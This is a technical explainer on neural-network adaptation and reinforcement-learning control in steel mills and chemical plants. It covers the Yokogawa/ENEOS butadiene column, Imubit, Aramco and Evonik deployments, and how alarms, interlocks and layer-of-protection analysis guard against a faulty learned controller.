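In their 1997 paper, Schlang and colleagues argued that most of Siemens's networks didn't need a proof of stability. The networks calculated settings in advance, outside the fast feedback loops, so a network's error couldn't circulate through those loops and grow. That is true within one strip, but each strip's measurements change the network, which then changes the settings for the next strip. In their patent, Broese and colleagues describe the method as a closed control loop that runs once per strip.

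How much the network learns from each strip therefore matters. In the simplest case, the correction to a predicted temperature works like the offset that corrects a soft sensor, and each strip removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error, called the adaptation rate. At a rate of 0.2, about 11% of a constant error remains after ten strips, but if a faulty thermometer reads 50 kelvins too high on one strip, the next prediction is wrong by 10 kelvins. A rate of 0.02 reduces that error to 1 kelvin but leaves 82% of a constant error after ten strips, so no single rate suits both constant errors and faulty readings.

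Siemens's earlier networks adapted at a constant rate. In *Method for controlling and pre-setting a steelworks or parts of a steelworks*, a patent filed in the United States in 2000, Schlang, Malisch and Gramckow (2004) say that online adaptation had clearly improved the steel but did not always converge, and that faulty adaptation could produce inferior steel or damage the mill. Their method changes the rate from strip to strip, using three quantities.

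The first is the information density, which measures how much the network has already learned from similar strips. In its simplest version it is

$$D(x)=\sum_k b_k(x)\,\frac{I_k}{\sum_j I_j}$$

Here *b<sub>k</sub>(x)* is how strongly strip *x* activates unit *k*, scaled so that each strip's activations add up to 1, and *I<sub>k</sub>* is the unit's total activation by all earlier strips. Suppose a network with two units has seen 1,000 strips, with *I*<sub>1</sub> = 990 and *I*<sub>2</sub> = 10. A common steel that activates the first unit at 0.9 has a density of 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.89. A rare steel that activates the second unit at 0.9 has a density of 0.11.

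The expected error is the average past error on similar strips, calculated from the same units. The current error is the difference between prediction and measurement on the strip that the mill has just rolled. Together they lead to five responses:

| Situation | Information density | Expected error | Current error | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal strip, well-trained network | High | Low | Low | Medium rate |
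| Rare steel, good prediction | Low | Not needed | Low | Medium rate |
| Rare steel, poor prediction | Low | Not needed | High | Faster |
| Probable faulty sensor | High | Low | High | Slower, or none for this strip |
| Unstable process | High | High | Not needed | Stops, with an optional alarm |

If a mill has rolled a steel a thousand times with an error of about 2 kelvins and the next strip shows an error of 50, the measurement is more likely to be wrong than the network, so the network should learn little or nothing from it. The same error on a steel the mill rarely rolls, such as one used for coins, probably means that the network needs much more training on that steel. If errors are still large after the mill has rolled a steel many times, more training is unlikely to help, so the software stops adapting and can send an alarm to a separate diagnostic system.

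The scheme makes good use of information the mill already has, but the three quantities aren't always enough to identify the cause of an error. Suppose a thermometer fails while the mill is rolling a rare steel. The density is low and the error is high, so the network learns faster from a false measurement. A slow drift in the thermometer is even harder to catch, because each error is small enough that the strip looks normal.

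Real, sudden changes cause the opposite problem. If new equipment raises the rolling force on a common steel, the pattern matches that of a faulty sensor, and the network stops learning when it needs to adapt. What happens next depends on how the software weights each strip in its averages. The patent allows strips learned at a low rate to count for less, in which case the expected error would hardly rise and the network could stay wrong for a long time. In the simplest version, every strip counts equally, so the expected error would eventually rise until the software diagnosed an unstable process and stopped the learning altogether. In either case, someone would have to find the cause.

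Stopping the adaptation also leaves the network running on its last weights. Skeirik's design for chemical plants had a flag that made the controller ignore a failing network. Schlang, Malisch and Gramckow don't describe an equivalent, although a hybrid could fall back on its physical model. They give no thresholds for "high" and "low" and no test results. Their patent is evidence that Siemens recognised the danger and had a plausible solution, but it doesn't show how well the solution worked.

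Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, warn that a model which adapts to new products can still mistake a failure for a new product and adapt to it unnoticed. They tested a method on 10,000 samples from a cold mill simulator they had developed with a Polish steel factory. Software detects a change in the data and retrains a model that looks for defects. It then shows an operator how each sensor's influence on the model's output has changed. In their example of a wearing bearing, the influence of one electric current reversed sign when the failure began. The operator makes the final judgement, but by then the model may already have adapted to the failure.

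Other researchers have tried to detect drift earlier. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) describes a method for sintering, which fuses fine iron ore into lumps for the blast furnace. Quality results arrive late, so the method looks for changes in the sensor readings and adjusts the model before then. Larger changes lead to more extensive retraining, which includes old examples so that the model stays accurate on them. The method predicted quality better than the alternatives on data from a real plant. A drawback of adjusting early is that a change in the readings alone can't show whether the ore or the sensor has changed. The paper lists real-time use in closed loop as future work.

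### What do mills use now?

Systems that combine physical models with adaptive networks are still on the market. In *Hot Strip Mill Automation and Modernization*, Primetals Technologies, which took over Siemens's metals business, advertises neural networks that adapt physical quantities such as the steel's resistance to deformation and the flow of heat. *Intelligent Combination of Basic Automation, Process Automation and Sensors Reduces Width Tolerances* (Rein, Gurrath and Tran, May 2026), by three of the company's engineers, describes a current system for controlling width. The system calculates the edger settings using physical models and online adaptation by neural networks. A radar gauge then measures the actual width, and fast conventional control corrects the remaining error. For arc furnaces, Primetals Technologies replaced SIMELT with Melt Expert, which combines SIMELT with another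 electrode control system.

Its competitor SMS group also builds on physical models. The company's *Self-learning, self-optimizing meta model for perfect control of the hot rolling process*, from about 2020, describes separate models for the furnace, rolling forces, strip shape and cooling. Another layer links them, and the company planned to make that layer learn and recommend responses to disturbances.

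*Development of Numerical Model Based Deep Learning for the Roll Force Prediction* (Cho and Kim, 2025) describes work at the South Korean steelmaker POSCO in which deep networks estimate the steel's properties and a numerical model calculates the roll force from those properties. The networks learn from detailed simulations that are too slow to run during production. *An analytical predictor machine learning corrector scheme for modeling lateral flow* (2025) similarly uses simulations to train a correction to simple formulas for how a strip spreads sideways.

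Adoption isn't universal. Salzgitter, another German steelmaker, has replaced a neural system, and thyssenkrupp still uses a fixed formula for strip width in the roughing mill at Duisburg. In *Prediction of Strip Width Deviation in Hot Strip Roughing Mills*, Ewen, Seitz and colleagues tested machine learning there in 2026 on records of 19,785 strips. On strips not used for training, a method based on decision trees had a typical error of 1.11 mm, slightly lower than the neural network's 1.18 mm. On the training strips, the errors were only 0.61 and 0.69 mm. Simpler versions of the models had a similar gap, which the researchers attribute mainly to how varied the strips are.

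## What happens when reinforcement learning sets the valves?

Siemens's short-stroke controller moved the edgers of a rolling mill without searching for the best movement, because that search was done during training. Reinforcement learning applies the same idea more widely. A controller learns a decision rule by trial and error, usually on a simulator, before the plant uses it. At one chemical plant in Japan, such a rule has set two valves on a distillation column since 2022.

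### A rule instead of a model

Engineers call the plant's readings the state, the control move the action and the score for its result the reward. The best decision rule is the one with the highest expected total reward:

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward after step *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the liquid level in a column is 45%, the target is 50%, and the reward is 10 minus the distance from the target. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) A small valve move brings the level to 47%, 49% and then 50%, for rewards of 7, 9 and 10. A large move brings it to 50%, then overshoots to 55% and falls back only to 54%, for rewards of 10, 5 and 6. With γ at 0.9, the three-step total is 23.2 for the small move and 19.4 for the large one, so the small move is better even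 though its first reward is lower.

Many methods estimate this total for every action in every state. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, give the underlying equation in terms of costs. In terms of rewards it is

$$Q(s,a)=E\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

The value *Q* of taking action *a* in state *s* is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, *s′*. Once the estimates are good, the controller picks the action with the highest *Q*.

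MPC can pursue the same goal, but a learned rule needs no search while the plant is running, and its training can include thousands of random disturbances.

However, a learned rule is less flexible than MPC. If an engineer lowers the cap on steam, MPC applies the new cap in its next plan. A learned rule stays within the new cap only if the cap was one of its inputs during training, or if separate logic limits its output. Bloor and colleagues add that standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the loop will be stable or that the controlled variable will eventually reach its setpoint.

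Limits on temperature or purity are harder still. The usual theory of constrained reinforcement learning restricts violations only on average. A rule that allows an average of one minute a day above the maximum temperature would also allow half an hour once a month. Bloor and colleagues say that process plants typically need every limit to hold at every step, during training as well as afterwards.

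### Why training happens on a simulator

Learning by trial and error involves bad moves, which on a real column could spoil product or cause an accident. It also takes too long. If each trial lasted eight hours, 10,000 trials would take about nine years.

Training in a simulator avoids both problems, but errors in the simulator can produce errors in the rule. If the simulator has the sign of a gain wrong, the rule learns to move the valve the wrong way. Training also tends to favor moves that look good only because the simulator is wrong, just as MPC's search can when its model is wrong.

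Some researchers train on plant records instead of a simulator, but the records contain only the moves that operators or controllers made. Standard methods tend to overestimate the value of moves that nobody tried, and without new trials nothing corrects the error. One remedy, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of moves that are missing from the records. This makes the learned rule safer but also keeps it closer to what the plant was already doing.

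### How FKDPP learns

The rule in the Japanese plant came from an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). The Japanese automation company Yokogawa developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST) in 2018. A Yokogawa consultant told Purdum (2025, *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes*) that the algorithm grew out of a method for training robots with many joints.

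The name describes the algorithm's parts. Dynamic policy programming limits how much the rule changes at each update. During training, the rule π gives each action a probability. In simplified form, the update maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected value of the new rule. The second measures how far the new rule has moved from the old one, and η sets how lightly that change is penalized. If two actions were equally likely and the latest trial makes the first look better by 1, a rule based entirely on that estimate would now always take the first action. With η at 1, the first action's probability rises only to 73%. This limits the damage from one misleading trial, which matters when there are few trials to learn from.

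The kernel measures similarity, and the algorithm uses it to estimate the value of a new situation from similar ones it has already tried. The published method therefore isn't a neural network, although it does the same job as one. The factorial part splits up the choice of action. Ten valves with five possible moves each have almost ten million combinations, but if the algorithm can choose for each valve separately, it has only 50 options to evaluate.

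Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara tested the version without the factorial part on a training rig at Yokogawa (*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, 2020). Water ran down through three tanks, and the task was to hold the level in the lowest tank at 30% by adjusting a valve above the highest. The delay between the valve and the lowest tank makes this hard to do by hand.

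The state consisted of the three levels, two flows and the valve position. Every two seconds the rule could change the valve by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points. The reward was

$$R=0.1\,\big(30-|L-30|\big)$$

where *L* is the level in the lowest tank. The reward is 3 at the target and zero when the tank is empty. Each trial began with an empty tank and lasted 200 steps. The algorithm learned from 30 trials, or 6,000 valve decisions, in about four hours.

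With one set of readings per step, the water level never settled within 5% of the target. With four sets, taken half a second apart, it settled in 82 seconds, probably because a single reading doesn't show how fast the level is changing. The learned rule opened the valve fully and began closing it before the water reached 30%.

A PID controller overshot and took 208 seconds. Once settled, though, it was more accurate, averaging a level of 29.96%, against 31.36% for the learned rule. Takami and colleagues had tuned the PID controller by a 1942 method known to cause overshoot, so a better-tuned one might have closed much of the gap. They report no test against disturbances, although the rig had a second pipe for creating them.

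The evidence for larger plants comes from simulation. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), Zhu, Cui and colleagues used a related algorithm on a commercial simulator of a whole chemical plant. The algorithm learned a stable control rule without being given a model of the plant, and it performed about as well as advanced model-based control. In a follow-up, *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (2022), Zhu, Takami and colleagues tried to make learning less dependent on well-chosen settings, which suggests that someone still had to choose them carefully.

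Yokogawa often advertises the figure of about 30 trials. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, attributes it to the company's knowledge of plant control, which reduces what the algorithm has to learn. Engineers therefore supply some of the knowledge themselves when they design the reward and choose the inputs. Needing only a few trials is very useful on real equipment like the tanks, or on a slow simulator. It matters much less on a fast simulator, because a computer can run a million trials overnight without spoiling any product.

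### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The plant at Yokkaichi makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. JSR owned it until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials has owned it since. One of its columns separates butadiene from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Steam and waste heat from other processes heat the column, and the waste heat varies. Rain or snow can upset the column by suddenly cooling the air around it.

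Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as they could. Plant staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the DCS and APC. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, says in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* that the company "did not want to replace PID or APC where they already work well".

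The project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information, and FKDPP learned its rule there. They then compared the rule's choices with live data and with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. They also asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the rule's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the team retrained it.

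Past data can support only part of this check. If an operator set a valve to 40% and the new rule would have chosen 45%, the records show only what happened after 40%. Statistical methods can reweight old outcomes by how likely the new rule is to make the same choices. But Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers always make the same move in the same situation, so when the new rule would choose a different move, the old outcome gets zero weight and engineers can't use it to evaluate the rule.

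In the next stage, the system ran in advisory mode for six months, and operators typed the recommendations they accepted into the DCS. The team could now see how the real column responded to the rule's moves. But because operators could reject bad recommendations, this stage couldn't show how well the rule would recover from its own mistakes.

After that, the rule sent its output to the two valves through the DCS. Fixed limits restricted its moves, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off. It ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. That is too short to reveal rare faults. The plant had aimed for at least 30 days of operation before a planned shutdown, according to a Yokogawa vice president in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process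 Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*.

Operators were nervous at first. Several phoned a supervisor during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the system, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Staff later said they had become comfortable with it and could learn from it. The system keeps the level within 5% of the target, and staff would like to reach 2%.

After nearly a year of further operation, ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system. Yokogawa's announcement (2023) reports stable control while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C over the year. By 2026, Sakura reported more than four years of routine use, through regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model.

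### How good are the results?

The four years of use are the strongest evidence, because a plant that can return to manual control at any time is unlikely to keep a troublesome system that long. The customer also presented the results himself, but at Yokogawa's user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article about the talk.

The best-known figure is a 40% cut in steam use and the associated carbon dioxide compared with manual control. A footnote in the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the column's steam. If a column used 10 tonnes an hour, 3 of them to maintain the level, a 40% cut in those 3 would save 12% of the total. In *Smart control, real impact* (2025), Donepudi, Wicmandy and two colleagues nevertheless apply the 40% to the whole column's steam consumption. All four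 work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC.

The column already made good product except during occasional brief upsets, so the perfect quality record is less impressive than it sounds. The Yokogawa vice president describes quality during the 35 days as equal to an average period of normal operation, so the benefits he can claim are lower energy use and less work for the operators.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on how much the rule needed updating. In its 2023 announcement, the company said that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. In its case study, it says that a new, more stable version went into service in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both accounts can be true only if they refer to different shutdowns or the engineers improved a model that would have worked anyway.

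The rule also doesn't seem to learn while it controls the plant. In the workflow that Donepudi and colleagues describe, training ends before the model reaches the plant, although they compare FKDPP to an engineer who is "constantly learning". Staff at Yokkaichi replace one version with another and can go back to the old one. This avoids the second feedback loop that Siemens created when its networks learned from every strip.

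### Was it a world first?

In a 2022 headline, Yokogawa claimed "a world first": AI had controlled a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. By then, chemical plants had been using neural networks in closed-loop control for more than two decades, for example at Chevron's polyethylene reactor.

A footnote limits the claim to AI that directly changes the manipulated variable in a chemical plant. In a DCS, "manipulated variable" usually means the signal to the valve, not the setpoint. Pavilion's network doesn't meet the definition because it only supplied a model. Siemens's short-stroke network directly determined how equipment moved, but in a steel mill. One of the 1990 patents allowed for a network that moved valves, but only as a design.

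The claim is plausible with those restrictions, but it rests on Yokogawa's own survey, which could easily have missed a system that a plant kept private or that its builders never called AI.

The 2023 announcement claimed another first, the formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. This time an outside firm, IoT Analytics, had searched public sources. The claim again depends heavily on the word "direct", because the American company Imubit was already selling controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Imubit's *Closed-Loop Physical AI for refining and gas processing* mentions more than seven years of closed-loop production use, which implies a start no later than 2019, but doesn't specify whether the earliest controllers used reinforcement learning. Imubit also calls itself the only company applying closed-loop reinforcement learning commercially at scale.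 Both vendors' claims depend on how they define their terms.

### Refineries and other plants

Imubit's method uses two neural networks. The first learns a model of a refinery unit from the unit's history, with some guidance from physical principles. The second learns a decision rule in millions of simulated runs on that model. The rule sends new targets every minute, within limits that engineers set, to the plant's existing APC, or to the DCS if there is no APC.

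The simulator comes from plant records, so the existing controls may have masked how the process responds to a control move, as they did for earlier neural models. The physical guidance presumably helps, but Imubit doesn't explain in its description how it keeps the gains correct.

Imubit says it has more than 100 closed-loop controllers worldwide, in cement and mining as well as refining and chemicals. It reports that closed-loop control at one refinery raised the recovery of jet fuel by 2% to 3% on top of the existing APC. It also reports a 33% reduction in furnace downtime at another site, but that came from predicting fouling and studying the choice of crude oil, so it is not evidence of how well reinforcement learning works as a controller.

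The refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes one application in more detail, on a debutaniser at the refiner Big West. This column, which separates petrol components from lighter gases, was too small and ran almost constantly near flooding, the point at which rising vapour keeps liquid from draining down the column. Operators reacted cautiously and in different ways, and the column often limited how much the upstream cracking unit could convert.

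Big West and Imubit trained a controller to adjust the heat supplied at the bottom and the temperature of the returning reflux. Senior operators checked the model's predictions before the controller ran in closed loop. Throughput rose by 2%, but the baseline in PTQ was operation that varied from one operator to the next, so some of the gain may come from consistency, as it probably did at the polymer plants.

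Yokogawa's largest announced project since Yokkaichi is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several coordinated FKDPP agents control the removal of acid gases there. Engineers trained the agents on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. Cook (2025) reports that the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity. These are early figures, and Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* notes that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

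The consultant who spoke to Purdum said that FKDPP shortened fermentation from 336 hours to 240 in a trial at a Japanese brewery. He also said that a typical project takes one to two years, mostly because of testing and validation. Donepudi and colleagues criticize conventional APC because a project takes seven or eight months. By Yokogawa's own figures, then, reinforcement learning takes longer to deploy, at least while the method is new.

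Evonik Oxeno's COMPAS, by contrast, runs in advisory mode, so the operator decides whether to follow its recommendations. *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (Evonik, November 2026) describes its use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions with physical models and trained fast models to reproduce the results. The system uses live data to find an efficient operating point, for example for separating 1-butene from similar molecules, and shows it on a dashboard. Evonik doesn't describe it as reinforcement learning. COMPAS cut steam use per unit of product by about 6% in its first applications, but the baselines differ too much to compare this with the 40% figure.

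| System | What it learned | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | A decision rule | Two valves, through the DCS |
| Aramco, Fadhili | Several coordinated decision rules | The process directly, through the DCS |
| Imubit's refinery controllers | A plant model and a decision rule | Targets for APC, or the DCS where there is none |
| Evonik Oxeno, Marl and Antwerp | Fast copies of physical simulations | A dashboard for operators |

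A rule that writes to APC has a conventional controller beneath it, which can reject a target that would break one of the controller's limits. At Yokkaichi, fixed limits and interlocks have to provide that protection. But controlling two valves on one column is a small task. A rule that sets targets for a whole cracking unit can cost the refinery far more money if it is slightly wrong for months.

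### Does it beat a well-tuned MPC?

Researchers had connected reinforcement learning and MPC long before Yokkaichi. In *Approximate dynamic programming approach for process control*, Lee and Wong assessed a close relative of reinforcement learning as a complement to MPC. Most later work has been done in simulation. Only a handful of the many control studies surveyed by Bloor and colleagues used real equipment.

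One reinforcement learning controller regulated the acidity of open tanks in which algae grow. It first learned to imitate a PID controller, then improved through daily retraining on the real process. It followed the setpoint better and with less control effort. Another controlled temperatures in an industrial distillation column, learning from records of manual operation before its final adjustment on the plant. Neither controller started with random moves, and neither result shows that reinforcement learning outperforms MPC.

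In simulation, learned rules sometimes beat MPC. The survey describes a study of a batch bioprocess in which a rule trained on an approximate model, and then trained further on the "true" process, outperformed nonlinear MPC. Such a result depends on how wrong the MPC's model is and whether anyone corrects it. A plant that has the data to retrain a learned rule could also use them to improve the MPC's model.

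Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, expect learned rules to match nonlinear MPC in theory but find that these rules struggle with hard limits in practice. They instead keep the PID loops and have a network choose the loops' settings and the numbers in the batch recipe, such as how fast to feed a reactor and when to stop. The network makes far fewer decisions per batch, and an operator can read the result as an ordinary recipe. On a simulated polymerisation reactor, this approach came close to the performance of optimal control.

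Others use learning to extend MPC. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) adds a learned estimate of long-term value to the controller's calculation and compares the result with a baseline MPC on a simulated reactor. The simulation is easier to control than a plant would be, since the controllers receive noise-free measurements of every state as well as future setpoints.

A trial that alternated between a learned rule and a recently retuned MPC on the same unit would settle which controls it better. None of the reports on the deployments described here includes such a trial. Imubit's extra 2% to 3% of jet fuel comes closest, because the refinery already had APC, but the company doesn't say how well that APC was tuned. At Yokkaichi, APC had failed to do the job, so the learned rule could be compared only with the operators.

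## What keeps a learned controller from causing an accident?

Control Global quotes Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials as saying that the AI model at Yokkaichi "was never the only safety barrier". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, likewise rates a design that tolerates failures above one that relies only on better AI.

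Suppose a network sets the steam flow to the methanol column. The column normally takes 5 tonnes an hour, but the network calculates 9. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) About ten barriers can prevent that number from leading to a burst column. Some act on the number, while others respond only after the pressure has risen.

### Checks before the steam valve moves

Software can check the readings before the network uses them. It can reject a temperature that is outside the instrument's range, that changes faster than the column's temperature could, or that hasn't changed for an hour. These checks catch a broken wire or a frozen instrument, but they miss a thermometer that reads 3 °C low. They also miss readings that are each normal but occur in a combination absent from the training data. TR 5469 warns that simple boundaries on the inputs are unlikely to reveal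 gaps in the training data, especially when there are many inputs.

Checking the readings together works better. Let *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> be the number of standard deviations by which the temperatures of two neighbouring trays differ from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. A common measure of how unusual the pair is, *D*, comes from

$$D^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

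If ρ is 0.95 and both tray readings are 1.5 standard deviations above average, *D* is about 1.5, which is ordinary. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, *D* is about 9.5, although each reading passes its own check. A value that high could mean that a sensor has failed or that the column is in a new condition, and either is a good reason to distrust the network's output.

If the 9 tonnes an hour gets through anyway, the DCS might still keep the steam between 4 and 6 tonnes an hour and let it change by at most 0.1 tonnes an hour each minute. The steam then takes ten minutes to rise from 5 to 6, where it stops, which gives people time to notice. Unlike limits on a model's gain, these limits hold whatever the network calculates. But 6 may still be far too much, since the right amount is zero if the condenser has lost its cooling water. The rate limit can also do harm by slowing a correct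 decision to cut the steam, so engineers may let the steam fall faster than it can rise.

TR 5469 points out that a network held within very narrow limits ends up behaving like the limiter, so the plant loses the benefit of having the network.

Fixed rules can make the permitted moves depend on the state of the plant. One rule might forbid any increase in steam while the cooling valve is fully open. Such rules catch bad moves in situations that engineers have thought of and miss them in others. They also have to allow for delay, since a column keeps boiling for a while after the steam is cut. TR 5469 suggests a method from control theory called a barrier function. If *p* is the pressure and *p*<sub>max</sub> is a limit of 1.4 bar, a simple version permits only steam flows for which

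$$\frac{dp}{dt}\le k\,(p_{\max}-p)$$

With *k* at 0.2 per minute, the pressure may rise by 0.04 bar a minute at 1.2 bar, by 0.02 at 1.3 bar and not at all at 1.4 bar. As long as the column can follow this rule, the pressure never passes the limit. The guarantee depends on a correct pressure reading, a reasonable model of how steam affects pressure, and enough control over the steam to slow the rise in time, so it could fail if cooling is suddenly lost.

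Someone also has to oversee the controller's limits. Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production* describes software that lets operators change a controller's constraints and move limits from the control room. That is useful when equipment is out of service, but a limit is weak protection if an operator can widen it on a busy night. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, says on the company's podcast that changes to basic control loops generally don't have to go through a plant's formal change-management procedure.

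A watchdog signal detects a crashed computer or a cut cable. The learned controller's computer adds 1 to a counter every few seconds, and if the counter stops for, say, 30 seconds, the DCS disconnects the controller. The watchdog doesn't detect a program that keeps running but calculates nonsense. It can also miss a frozen network if another part of the program does the counting, so the counter should advance only when the network completes a calculation.

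After a check fails, the DCS can return to conventional control automatically. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies ask plant owners to set thresholds for this switch. If the network mistakenly raises the steam to 6 tonnes over ten minutes and then crashes, holding the last setpoint keeps the steam too high. Returning to a preset 5 tonnes avoids this, provided that 5 tonnes is safe in the present conditions. The switch must also happen while the backup can still bring the plant to a safe state. At Yokkaichi, where conventional automation had failed, the fallback is presumably an operator.

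Knowing when to switch is harder than switching. According to TR 5469, networks that classify their inputs often give wrong answers with high confidence, so a network's own confidence can be a poor trigger for switching. Several networks can vote instead, but networks trained on the same records and fed by the same thermometer may well make the same mistake. TR 5469 suggests varying the training data, the sensors and the development teams. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) proposes a separate monitor for the AI's inputs and outputs, with a person supervising it and deciding what to do.

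An operator can also switch the controller off without waiting for an automatic check. People notice odd behaviour that no rule describes, but they can miss a fast problem or one that looks normal on the screen. CISA warns that when AI acts directly on a process, trouble can escalate before operators notice it. Operators may also lose the skill to run the process by hand. CISA's guidance recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, including separate instruments and their own senses.

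### Alarms, interlocks and the relief valve

If all of this fails, the pressure climbs until the alarm sounds. The alarm responds to any cause of high pressure, foreseen or not, but it won't sound if its sensor reads too low. It also depends on an operator who understands it and acts in time, which is less likely if a dozen other alarms are sounding.

An interlock acts without the operator. Marszal's example on the Kenexis podcast is a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes in a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. In some refinery units the tubes hold hydrogen and toxic hydrogen sulphide at more than 1,000 psi (about 70 bar). The usual interlock shuts off the fuel when the flow is low. But restarting the heater means purging the firebox and relighting the burners, and meanwhile the product can go off specification. Because the tubes usually survive for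 a while, some companies have the control system turn the fuel down to a minimum flame first and delay the shutdown.

This interlock works well when a pump fails, but it gives no protection against a faulty flowmeter if the controller and the interlock both rely on that flowmeter.

The safety instrumented system is separate from the controls, so it shuts off the steam whatever the network is doing. It doesn't protect against hazards for which nobody designed a safety function, and a fault in it can stay hidden until the next test. The first edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in process plants, also requires a manual way to trigger the shutdown independently of the system's logic, such as an emergency stop button, unless the plant's safety specification directs otherwise (IEC, 2003).

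The relief valve relieves high pressure from almost any source, but it doesn't protect against temperatures that weaken the metal, and deposits can block it. Engineers size it for a particular worst case, so a plant that later fits a bigger steam valve to give its controller a wider range of steam flow has to check that the relief valve is still large enough.

### Multiplying the layers

Engineers estimate the combined effect with a layer of protection analysis. They multiply the yearly frequency of the starting failure by the probability that each layer fails when needed:

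$$f_{\text{accident}}=f_{\text{failure}}\times P_{\text{alarm}}\times P_{\text{safety system}}\times P_{\text{relief}}$$

Suppose the controller drives the column towards overpressure once in ten years. Suppose also that the alarm and operator fail one time in ten, and that the safety system and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. The result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 accidents a year, or one in a million years.

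Multiplying in this way is valid only if the layers are independent. Each must still work after the controller and the other layers have failed, and no single cause should disable several of them.

| Case | Controller failures a year | Alarm and operator fail | Safety system and relief both fail | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 years |
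| Ten times as many demands | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 100,000 years |
| Alarm uses the controller's faulty signal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 100,000 years |
| Both of these | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Deposits can block the safety sensor and relief valve together | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0011 | 91,000 years |

In the second case every safeguard works as well as before, but they are needed more often because the controller is worse. In the third, the faulty signal that misleads the controller also keeps the alarm from sounding, so the alarm adds no protection. If only half of the controller's failures came from that signal, the alarm would fail 55% of the time on average, and the accident would happen once in about 180,000 years. The last case assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance that deposits have blocked both devices, which is ten times the chance that both fail separately. IEC uses plugging as its example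 of a common cause that designers should consider.

The controller's 0.1 has some basis in IEC 61511, under which analysts may not assume that an ordinary control system has a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Most companies round this to 0.1 a year. Marszal, on the Kenexis podcast, calls the figure very pessimistic for a typical loop, because it implies about ten such failures a year in a small plant with 100 loops. He still accepts it because people also make mistakes, such as leaving a loop in manual.

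The same figure may be optimistic for a learned controller. A worn-out transmitter fails at a random time, but a network repeats a wrong output whenever the same conditions return. If those conditions occur in every cold spell, the controller could fail several times in one winter.

### How much credit can the control system claim?

The checks on the network's output don't appear in the calculation above. The IEC standard lets analysts count a control system that doesn't meet the standard as a protection layer, but they may only claim that it reduces the risk by less than a factor of ten. The 2016 edition also allows a claim of exactly ten. That edition limits how many times analysts may count the same control system, as Marszal explains on the Kenexis podcast. The system can supply at most one protection layer if it caused the problem, and at most two otherwise.

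On the methanol column, an alarm that runs through the DCS uses up this allowance. The output limits, fixed rules, watchdog and automatic fallback then earn no credit, however useful they are in practice. They also can't bring the starting frequency below the 0.1 floor unless the company designs and maintains the loop to the safety standard. A learned controller on its own computer still moves the valves through the DCS, so the cautious choice is to count the two as one system, though a vendor might argue that they are separate.

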